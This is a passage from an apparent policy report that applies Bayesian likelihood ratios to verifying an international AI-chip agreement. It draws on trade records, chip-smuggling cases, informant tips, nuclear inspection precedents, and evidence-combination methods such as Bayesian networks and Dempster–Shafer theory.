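Epoch's 25% also suggests that finding nothing in trade records is only weak evidence against a secret purchase. If a search had a one in four chance of exposing a secret purchase of 10,000 chips, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and would lower a 10% probability of such a purchase to 7.7%. The 25% is a rate for smuggled chips in general, so it may not hold for a single scheme, and a government's scheme might be harder to expose than a smuggler's.

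### When two countries' figures disagree

Each international sale should appear in two sets of customs statistics, the exporter's and the importer's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices alleged in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

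Mismatches can also have innocent causes. Importers often record the country where goods were made, while exporters record the next destination, and the two may value or classify the same server differently. A government would need to know how large such mismatches usually are for ordinary goods before it could give this one a likelihood ratio.

The method also works better because only one side had anything to hide. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so a Chinese importer had little reason to lie to Chinese customs. A state cheating on a treaty would have a reason to lie, and it controls its own customs service.

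A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch between records. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Malaysia might have been building data centers or passing the machines on to China. Either would produce the same surge, so it could justify a closer look but would barely change the odds of diversion.

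### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, is the closest thing to a public test of a chip balance. According to reporting cited by Epoch, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is 37% of the imports, which is far too large to be explained by ordinary counting errors.

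The gap doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia hadn't cataloged, and Epoch's model allows that none were diverted. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reported in November 2026 that the authorities had disclosed no charges against the company and had not established the suspected diversion.

The investigation was also slow. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce spotted suspicious activity and opened a case in 2024, then asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The joint statement gives no count of the chips they found. Seventeen months later, Singapore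 and Malaysia were still investigating whether servers had moved from Malaysia to other countries.

Politics may account for some of the delay. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of holding back restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reported. A treaty inspectorate would face similar pressure, since accusing a member could damage the agreement the inspectorate is meant to protect. A balance that takes two years to settle can support a penalty but comes too late to stop a training run that lasts a few days.

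The Super Micro case had a similar lag. Epoch notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to the buyer and the indictment that made the allegations public. Prosecutors say the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use most of the servers it ordered. Inspectors could look for such mismatches early by comparing each company's purchases with the power and floor space of its data centers.

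### Trackers and end-use checks

US authorities have also followed chips by hiding tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025). The devices were typically in the packaging, and the authorities used them only for selected shipments already under investigation.

A tracker that turns up in China is strong evidence that its shipment was diverted. A tracker that stays in Malaysia is much weaker evidence that the servers stayed there, since a smuggler could unpack them and leave the box behind. Because investigators choose shipments that already look suspicious, the results don't show how much diversion occurs overall. Trackers in randomly chosen shipments would work like spot checks only if smugglers didn't look for them, which is harder to count on now that the practice is public.

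An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are with the declared buyer and serve the declared purpose. Staged replicas allegedly fooled inspectors in the Super Micro case, and goods may also be diverted after a visit. Epoch's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget for the job and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap, so they would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports and use private auditors for much of the rest. CNAS's proposed program of 30,000 random inspections a year would cost only 2–3% of that request and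 need about 30 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks each. But BIS also polices many goods other than AI chips, and it chooses whom to visit based on suspicion, so a clean visit is evidence about one company but weak evidence about a country's whole stock.

Avellar and Grunewald's cheaper alternative is to estimate a chip's location by timing its responses. This works poorly while chips are in transit or in warehouses, which is largely when diversion through intermediaries happens.

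### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent some of the servers that investigators traced to Southeast Asia, so those servers never needed to enter China. A New York Times investigation based on thousands of shipping records, described in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), found that Aivres, a California server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur, had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to the region between April 2024 and February 2026. Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using the servers. The US government had blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but the restrictions did not name Aivres.

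Until recently, even accurate records of Chinese customers at a foreign data center were weak evidence of a violation. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS released a rule to change this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know the data center will provide significant computing capacity to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold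 is roughly 760 H100s, less than a tenth of the hidden stock in the running example.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies based in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. License applications and these reports should give the US government better records of the routes that smugglers have used. Suppliers are also expected to record how each foreign data center checks its customers and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already serving the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

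These records come from the companies that profit from the sales, and the rule depends on what a supplier knows, so a well-disguised customer could still buy chips. The rule would mainly help a chip balance by improving import figures for the five countries. It would do less to show who uses the chips. If Malaysia declared every chip in its data centers and rented them to a company from another treaty state, both countries' balances would add up, and the other state would gain the computing power without hiding any chips.

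## Intelligence reports, and the absence of them

Much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from people who were willing to talk about it. According to CNAS, Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. A government watching a treaty partner would get similar material from informants, intercepted messages and its own analysts. To combine a tip with spot checks or trade records, the government first has to turn the tip into a likelihood ratio.

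### From a tip to a likelihood ratio

Suppose an informant reports that the imaginary state has a secret data center. The government needs to estimate how likely it was to receive such a report this year if the state is diverting chips, and how likely if the state is honest. If it assumes 30% and 5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6, and the probability of diversion rises from 10% to 40%. The 5% is easy to neglect, because people who receive a vivid report tend to ask whether it could be true, not how often honest states attract reports like it.

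The ratio also depends on how specific a report must be to count. Analysts can check an informant's claim if it includes an address and a delivery date. Reports that specific might arrive in 10% of years with diversion and 0.5% of years without it, a ratio of 20. They would be rarer than vague rumors but much stronger evidence.

A large country with many exiles, rivals and journalists will produce false tips every year. Suppose they arrive at random, averaging two a year, and a hidden project would add an average of 0.36 genuine ones, which gives a 30% chance of at least one. If k tips arrive in a year, the likelihood ratio is

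(2.36/2)^k × e^(−0.36)

Two tips give a ratio of 0.97, which barely changes the government's initial assessment. Even five tips give only 1.6. To learn more, analysts have to separate the good tips from the bad.

### Grading sources

Many intelligence services use the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. Analysts give each report a letter for the source's record and a number for how believable the information is.

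| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades are meant to be separate, so that a trustworthy source can pass on a doubtful story (B4) and a known liar can say something true (E1). In practice analysts tend to merge them. Researchers who studied a US Army exercise in the 1960s found that the two grades usually matched, as in B2 or C3.

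*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu, 2022) reports two small experiments, in which 25 and 27 professional analysts saw pairs of grades and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers to the same question. The grades are therefore least informative when they differ most, which is when the second grade should add the most.

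Even perfectly consistent grades would not be likelihood ratios, because "probably true" describes how likely the claim is after an analyst has considered the report, and so includes the analyst's prior. If the analyst means 70% and began at 10%, the report's likelihood ratio was 21. If the analyst began at 50%, the ratio was 2.3, and a government starting from 10% should end up at 21%, not 70%.

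Grade 1 can also lead to double counting, because it rewards agreement with other evidence. If an analyst grades a tip as confirmed because it fits a gap in the chip balance, and the government then multiplies by separate ratios for the tip and the gap, the government counts the gap twice. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. An intelligence report that drew on the same trade data would share a source with the trade evidence.

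Analysts could avoid these problems by estimating both parts of the ratio directly, namely how often a report like this would arrive if chips were being diverted and how often it would arrive if they were not. To do this well, they would need records of past tips and their outcomes, and no such records exist for AI chips.

### What silence is worth

A year without a tip is evidence against diversion. If outsiders have a 30% chance each year of exposing a hidden project, such a year has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the probability of diversion from 10% to 7.2%. The same rule applies to a satellite search that finds nothing. If honest states also attract a false report in 5% of years, the ratio becomes 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, and the probability falls only to 7.6%.

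Under Bayes' rule, the absence of evidence is evidence of absence, provided that evidence had some chance of turning up, contrary to US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's 2002 remark about Iraq that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A government that would become more suspicious after a tip has to become less suspicious without one. In the example, a tip arrives 7.5% of the time and raises the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to 40%. No tip arrives the other 92.5% of the time, and the estimate falls to 7.6%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 10%.

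The ratios for successive quiet years can't simply be multiplied, though. Five years at 0.7 each would give a ratio of 0.17 and a probability of diversion of 1.8%. But suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, with a 60% chance of exposure each year, and the other half are so well run that nobody outside ever hears of them. The average chance of exposure in the first year is still 30%. After five quiet years, the careless projects would almost certainly have been exposed, but the well-run ones would still be hidden. The ratio is therefore 0.505 and the probability of diversion is about 5.3%, which further quiet years would barely lower.

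Chip smugglers resemble the careless half because they have to advertise and talk to find customers. A state that diverts chips for its own use doesn't need customers, and it can jail people who speak to foreigners, so its chance of exposure in a year could be far below 30%.

### How long secret nuclear sites stayed secret

The best record of states hiding large technical projects comes from nuclear programs. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar behind false walls that hid its shape. American analysts had noticed the building but did not know its purpose until they saw photographs of the interior in the spring of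 2007. Israel bombed it that September.

| Site | Construction began | Outsiders identified it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2000–01 | August 2002 | Up to 2 years |
| Fordow | 2006, with earlier work in 2002–04 | Announced September 2009 | 3 to 7 years |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years |

With the shorter figure for Fordow, outsiders exposed three sites in about 11 site-years. If a site's chance of exposure was constant, that is a rate of 3/11, or 0.27 per year, which gives a 24% chance in any one year. The longer figure gives 18%. The 30% in the example is therefore not unreasonable, but three cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if they were a fair sample, the annual chance could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 50%.

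They are not a fair sample, because a site that nobody ever found can't appear in the table. Adding one site that stayed hidden for 20 years would lower the rate to 3/31 and the annual chance to 9%. A North Korean case hints at what could be missing. The public learned of a new enrichment hall there because North Korea chose to show it to the American scientist Siegfried Hecker in November 2010. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in an existing building at Yongbyon, a complex that foreign satellites had photographed for years, and North Korea had expelled the inspectors only 19 months before Hecker's visit.

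Epoch AI has estimated the total number of smuggled chips, and the documented allegations cover a little under half of its median estimate. Across the estimate's 90% range, the share runs from under a fifth to all of the total. This is a weak check, because the estimate depends partly on the same allegations, and outsiders would probably be less likely to notice a single scheme of 10,000 chips.

Delays like those in the table would also matter more for chips than they did for nuclear sites. Outsiders identified all three sites before the sites could make material for a bomb, because such plants take years to build and run. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited training run within days of opening, so finding it after three years would be far too late. Not every country would get the attention that Western and Israeli agencies gave to Iran and Syria.

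### A false alarm: Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

Intelligence reports that seem to support each other can all be wrong. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories. Most of the detail came from one of them, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. American military intelligence had already labeled another of the four a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the analysts who used his report. If each report had a likelihood ratio of 6, treating the four as independent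 would raise a 10% prior to 99%, while treating them as one report would raise it to only 40%.

Suspicion can increase the number of false reports. Agencies looked hard at Iraq, exiles who wanted a war had reasons to supply stories, and analysts believed those stories because they already thought Iraq had the weapons. If heavy scrutiny raised the chance of a tip to 45% with diversion and 20% without it, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2.25. A government should therefore give less weight to tips about the states it distrusts most, where its prior already accounts for much of its conclusion.

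UN inspectors looking for chemical, biological and missile programs in Iraq carried out 731 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no banned stockpiles. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. If inspectors had no chance of finding real weapons, officials could reasonably have dismissed the result, but it still would not have been evidence of guilt.

### Estimates for covert AI projects

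Nobody has a detection record for covert AI projects, so the available figures are judgments. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario has the United States and China making a deal in 2029, published a separate analysis of how much computing capacity a state could keep out of such a deal. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80% interval and assumes that the US also carries out its side of the plan competently.

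In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval covers 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million. Someone, apparently a member of the group, replied that this figure doesn't yet account for detection.

The group therefore first estimates how many chips a state could divert in the run-up to the deal, when chips are moving and inspections have not begun. It then considers whether other governments would discover the project afterwards, and how fast the project could advance. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world uses roughly half of global capacity for AI research, and the project has about 0.5% as much, so the group expects it to progress slowly. That forecast also depends on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing chips. One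 reader asked what would prevent a covert project from rediscovering methods that the rest of the world had agreed not to use. The group would hold back research on algorithms because ideas can leak to a covert project more easily than chips can.

By 2040 in the scenario, the group is very confident that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and AI verification that protects companies' secrets. Without that technology, it still thinks other governments would very likely detect a project of 500,000, but is less sure. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) wrote that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thought further work could improve the analysis a lot.

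A diversion of 10,000 chips would be 0.05% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world today, half the lower end of the group's interval. If a state could divert 0.1% before a deal without leaving unambiguous evidence, the absence of such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a diversion half that size. The smaller diversion might still leave ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained shipment, so the absence of ambiguous evidence would be weak evidence against it.

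### Inspecting on a tip

A tip is most useful when it names a place that inspectors can visit. Suppose the informant in the first example gives an address, and the government puts the probability of diversion at 40%. If the state is diverting chips, the address has an 80% chance of being right, and inspectors who go to the right place have a 90% chance of recognizing what they find, so a visit would expose the diversion 72% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.28, and the probability falls from 40% to 16%. That is still above the original 10%, because the informant may have been right that the state was diverting chips but given the wrong address.

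Real tips can be much less reliable. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, said in 2003 that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites they visited because of intelligence tips, and none of the three held weapons of mass destruction.

Delay weakens the result further. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for several months while it renovated the site. When inspectors did take samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Chips leave no such particles, so inspectors who arrived two weeks late at an emptied data center could find oversized power lines and cooling equipment, but those would not prove which chips had been there.

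Inspectors must keep the results of tip-led visits separate from random spot checks, because the formulas for spot checks assume that every declared chip was equally likely to be drawn. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and 300 random checks find none missing. A tip then sends inspectors to a building with 2,000 declared chips, where 5 of the 50 they check are missing. Pooling the results would give 5 missing out of 350, or 1.4%, and wrongly suggest about 14,000 missing chips nationwide. The building was not a random draw, since inspectors went there on a tip that chips were missing. The visit suggests about 200 missing chips in that building, and the random checks remain the evidence about the other 998,000.

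Pooling clean results leads to the opposite mistake. If inspectors treat 300 clean checks from a building named in a tip and 300 clean random checks as one sample of 600, they get a likelihood ratio of 0.0024. But suppose that if the state were diverting chips, there would be a 50% chance that many were missing from that building. The clean visit then has a ratio of about 0.5 and the combined ratio is about 0.025, so the evidence against diversion is about ten times weaker than the pooled figure implies.

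### Planted tips

An adversary can also send false tips on purpose. A rival might do it to get an honest state into trouble. A cheating state might report one of its own clean buildings, so that inspectors waste a visit and trust the next informant less. Either could learn which kinds of report make inspectors act.

If planted tips arrive in 10% of years whether or not the state is diverting, the chance of at least one tip in a year rises from 30% to 37% with diversion and from 5% to 14.5% without it. The ratio of these chances drops from 6 to about 2.6, so a tip raises the probability of diversion only to 22%. Many false tips would hurt verification even if analysts recognized most of them, because inspectors can make only a limited number of visits.

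*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise. Technical collection will become cheap, the article says, while electronic communication may become less secure, so information from human agents will matter more. Unlike a forged document, a human agent can answer follow-up questions. But Curveball answered questions too, and American analysts relied on him even though their own agencies had not interviewed him before the Iraq war.

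### Insiders who might report

Whistleblower programs try to raise the chance of a genuine tip by giving insiders a safe way to report. Their value depends on how many people know. If n people each have a probability p of reporting in a given year, and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a hidden site with 100 informed staff, a p of only about 0.36%, or one person in 280, gives a 30% chance a year. With 20 informed staff, the same p gives 7%. A state could reduce the number of informed staff by telling most of its technicians that the site was an ordinary commercial data center. Running servers looks much the same whatever the legal status of the chips, whereas workers at a secret enrichment plant would be harder to fool.

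People also don't decide independently whether to inform, because the arrest of one informant frightens everyone else. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An effective program would need to get informants and their families out of the country, which is difficult to arrange openly with the government they are accusing.

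Rewards for informants would bring in more true reports and more false ones, so they help only if analysts can tell them apart. Informants who supply serial numbers would be especially useful, because inspectors could compare the numbers with makers' shipping records. A person inventing a story would struggle to produce serial numbers of real chips that appear in no declared inventory.

### Evidence that governments can't show

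A government that receives a good tip may be unable to use it openly, because the details could reveal the source. The American, British and French governments had watched Fordow for years before they announced it, days after Iran admitted to a new plant in a short letter to the IAEA. Until then, the IAEA had not reported Fordow, although those governments knew of it. The likelihood ratio for an absence of reports therefore depends on who has received none. If an ally might know of a hidden site and keep quiet, a government is less likely to hear of it, so a year without reports is weaker evidence that no such site exists.

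Secret evidence also leaves parties with different estimates of the probability of cheating. A government with the informant's report could be at 40% while the inspectorate and the accused state's friends are still at 10%, and it can't just ask them to accept its number. Scher and colleagues put verification at the center of their proposed agreement because the United States and China don't trust each other, and neither would accept an unexplained accusation of cheating from the other.

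Sharing intelligence can make it more accurate, since outsiders can find mistakes. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA quickly established that they were forgeries, which American agencies had failed to do.

An inspection can turn secret evidence into evidence that everyone can see. If inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips at an address, nobody needs to know how they got the address. The IAEA tried something close to this in February 1993, when its board saw American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites in North Korea and demanded access. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was itself evidence, although a state might also refuse to protect a military secret unrelated to the treaty.

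Even a successful visit can endanger the source. If only six people knew about a hidden site and inspectors drive straight to it, the state has six suspects. Inspectors could hide the tip by also visiting four extra sites chosen at random. The state would then find it harder to tell a leak from bad luck. The inspectorate's statisticians would still need to know which of the five sites came from the tip, or they would make the pooling mistake with the results.

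## Putting the evidence together

Suppose an inspectorate has monitored the imaginary state for a year and found nothing wrong. All 300 spot checks were clean, power use matched the prediction, a search found no hidden sites, the chip balance closed, and no informant came forward. All five results favor compliance, but some are evidence only that no declared chips were removed, while others are mainly evidence that no chips went undeclared.

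### One full case

The government starts with a 90% probability that the state is compliant, 5% that it removed 10,000 chips and 5% that it never declared 10,000 chips. It updates these probabilities as in the earlier spot-check example, but now each result has two likelihood ratios, one for each way of cheating. The table shows the probabilities after each step.

| Evidence | Ratio, removed chips | Ratio, never-declared chips | Compliant | Removed | Never declared |
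|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 300 clean spot checks | 0.049 | 1 | 94.5% | 0.26% | 5.25% |
| Matching power reading (σ = 3%) | 0.95 | 1 | 94.5% | 0.24% | 5.25% |
| Search finds no hidden site | 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.13% | 2.70% |
| Chip balance closes (σ = 50,000) | 1 | 0.98 | 97.2% | 0.13% | 2.65% |
| A year without tips | 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.0% | 0.09% | 1.87% |

The search and the quiet year count against both ways of cheating, because removed chips need a new building and people to run them just as never-declared chips do. The final line comes from

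P(compliant) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.0008 + 0.0172) = 98.0%

Spot checks alone would have given 94.5%, and the other four results alone would have given 96.4%. Increasing the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 would raise the final figure only to 98.1%, because about 95% of the remaining suspicion concerns chips that were never on the list.

The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, but it changes how useful each method looks. Spot checks add 4.5 percentage points when they come first and 1.6 when they come last. Likelihood ratios are therefore a better way to compare methods, because they don't depend on the order.

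The spot-check ratio follows from the sampling arithmetic if the sample is random and inspectors recognize every fake. The 0.5 and the 0.7 are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often a search would miss a hidden AI data center or how often a covert project would go a year without a leak. The three hiding methods considered earlier gave 0.72 for the search, so 0.5 is fairly optimistic. The next table shows the probability of compliance for other values.

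| Ratio for the search | Quiet year 0.5 | Quiet year 0.7 | Quiet year 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.72 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.9 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |

All of these figures look high, but the probability of diversion is more than five times as large in the table's worst case (4.4%) as in its best (0.8%).

The same arithmetic works when the evidence conflicts. If an informant does come forward, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 6 for either kind of cheating, the probability of compliance falls from 97.2% to 85.4% instead of rising to 98.0%. Nearly all the suspicion then falls on never-declared chips. More spot checks would not test the informant's claim, so inspectors would have to look for an undeclared site. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, when the IAEA finds a significant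 anomaly, it asks the state for clarification first by default, and can then repeat measurements or request more access than usual. The state's answer is further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio.

### When two signals fail together

The calculation multiplied the ratios as if each result were independent of the others once the government knew whether, and how, the state was cheating. In *Hints and Evidence*, Newton (2024) criticizes evaluations of arms control verification for a similar shortcut, arguing that they either leave out the wider system or add up the performance of its parts without considering how those parts affect one another.

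Suppose two signals each have a 20% chance of missing cheating and never give a false alarm. If they are independent, two negative results have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Now suppose that half the time the second signal repeats the first, perhaps because both analysts used the same satellite images. If the state is cheating and the first signal is negative, the second is also negative with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the combined ratio is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A 10% prior probability of cheating then falls to 1.3% instead of 0.44%, so a government that assumed independence would underestimate the probability of cheating by a factor of three.

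In the worked case, the search and the quiet year are the likeliest pair to fail together. A state that disguises its building well probably also chooses its staff well. Suppose half of all cheaters are careful, with a 90% chance of escaping the search and a 95% chance of a year without tips. The other half are careless, with chances of 10% and 45%. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7, but the chance of escaping both is

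0.5 × 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.45

instead of 0.35, and the probability of compliance is 97.5% instead of 98.0%.

The mistake grows with repetition. If the second year is as quiet as the first and the government multiplies again, counting the chip balance only once, its confidence reaches 99.3%. If some cheaters are careful and others careless, it should reach only 98.0%, because most projects that go undetected in the first year are the careful ones.

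### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows such shared causes in a diagram, where each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its causes. When someone enters an observation, software recalculates the probabilities of all the other nodes.

For the imaginary state, one node would hold the three possibilities (compliant, removed, never declared), with arrows to the spot checks, the power reading and the chip balance. Another arrow would run to a node for how careful the cheater is, which would have its own arrows to the search and the tips. At that second node, the network would do the calculation that gave 0.45. It would work out the probability of the evidence given each kind of cheater and then average over the kinds, whereas blind multiplication averages each signal separately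 and then multiplies the averages.

A small and loyal crew would weaken both whistleblower programs and staff interviews, so the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" would need a similar node with arrows to those two.

### A published network for a warhead inspection

Researchers at Imperial College London and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, have built a network for an imaginary inspection. A host country presents a closed box that it says contains a nuclear weapon. To protect the design, the inspectors may not look inside. They use an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation and shows a green light if it detects plutonium with the agreed mix of isotopes, and a red light otherwise.

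The host builds a pool of these devices. The inspectors choose one or two to use and take some unused ones away to look for tampering. The network includes a node for whether the host is cheating and another for the method, which may be tampering with the devices, putting a substitute source of plutonium in the box, or both. Another node uses the hypergeometric formula, as in spot checks on a short list, to calculate the chance that the inspectors pick a tampered device to examine.

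In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues initially gave the three cheating methods equal probability. They describe some of their other probabilities as arbitrary, and the largest probability tables have thousands of entries. To deal with this, Beaumont and Huth (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, left doubtful entries as unknowns with limits and used software to find the highest and lowest answers the network could give.

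The overall chance that the inspectors find tampering ranges from practically zero to 19.7%, depending on which cheating method the host favors. The published results fit a formula that multiplies 19.7% by the probability that a cheating host would tamper with devices at all. Examining devices would never expose a host that only used a substitute source. Beaumont and Huth recommend a portal monitor, which detects radioactive material being carried in or out. Checking a list of chips has the same limitation, because it cannot reveal chips that were never on the list.

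The network can also guide spending. If the host was cheating, examining five devices instead of one raised the chance of finding tampering by up to 31 percentage points. Examining five was worse only when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the inspectors' skill in that case and optimistic ones in the one-device case.

Nuclear analysts have built larger models as well. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models* describes work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on Bayesian networks that combine text, sensor readings and images to assess a country's nuclear activities. According to *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information*, the laboratory built several linked models, some for a whole country and some for single sites, instead of a single model, so that different experts could work on the parts they understood.

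*The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* reports that, to validate one model, the laboratory examined whether it helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of proliferation experts. This is a weak test because the experts can be wrong. In 2002, most American analysts wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and a network that reproduced their judgments would have made the same mistake.

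### Dempster–Shafer theory

Much of the research on combining safeguards evidence uses Dempster–Shafer theory instead of Bayes' rule. The IAEA judges a state by more than 900 indicators, and its experts often can't evaluate all of them (Kabak and Ruan, *A cumulative belief degree-based approach for missing values in nuclear safeguards evaluation*). Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possibility, even when the analyst knows nothing about an indicator, whereas Dempster–Shafer theory lets the analyst leave part of the judgment unassigned. *Improving nuclear safeguards evaluation through enhanced belief rule-based inference methodology* (2009) applies a version of the theory to the IAEA's list of signs of nuclear activity, and *An evidential evaluation of nuclear safeguards* (2019) uses it to deal with missing values.

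In this theory, an analyst distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities for each piece of evidence. A round of spot checks would catch removed chips 95.1% of the time, so after a clean round the analyst could put 0.951 on the set "compliant or never declared" and the remaining 0.049 on the set of all three possibilities. For the search, the analyst would put 0.5 on "compliant" and 0.5 on the set of all three.

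Dempster's rule combines two sources by pairing each set of possibilities from one with each set from the other, multiplying the two sets' masses, and assigning the product to the possibilities they share. It discards pairs that share none and scales up the remaining masses to total 1.

For the five results in the worked case, the rule gives compliance a "belief" of 66% and a "plausibility" of 100%. Belief is the mass that supports only compliance, and plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. The plausibility is 1.6% for removed chips and 34% for never-declared chips, which are the products of the likelihood ratios in the table's two columns. If the analyst adds the 90/5/5 prior as another source, the rule gives exactly the Bayesian answer, 98.0%.

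The 66% therefore describes the evidence without any prior, and reading it as the probability of compliance would be badly misleading. Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, so an analyst who enters the same search twice raises its support for compliance from 0.5 to 0.75 without learning anything.

The rule can give strange results when sources conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that the state is compliant, and another is 99% sure that chips were never declared. Each gives the remaining 1% to removed chips and zero to the other's preferred explanation. Removed chips are the only explanation that both consider possible, so the rule gives that explanation a probability of 100%. If each analyst instead gave 98% to their own preferred explanation and 1% to each of the other two, the probability of removed chips would be 0.5%. The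 zeros cause the absurd result, and treating the same numbers as Bayesian likelihoods would produce it too, so analysts should never assign exactly zero to something that could happen.

### P-values

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis is true. Testing the hypothesis that the state is honest can give evidence of cheating but not of honesty. An honest state passes every check, so a round with no failed checks has a p-value of 1 no matter how many chips the inspectors test.

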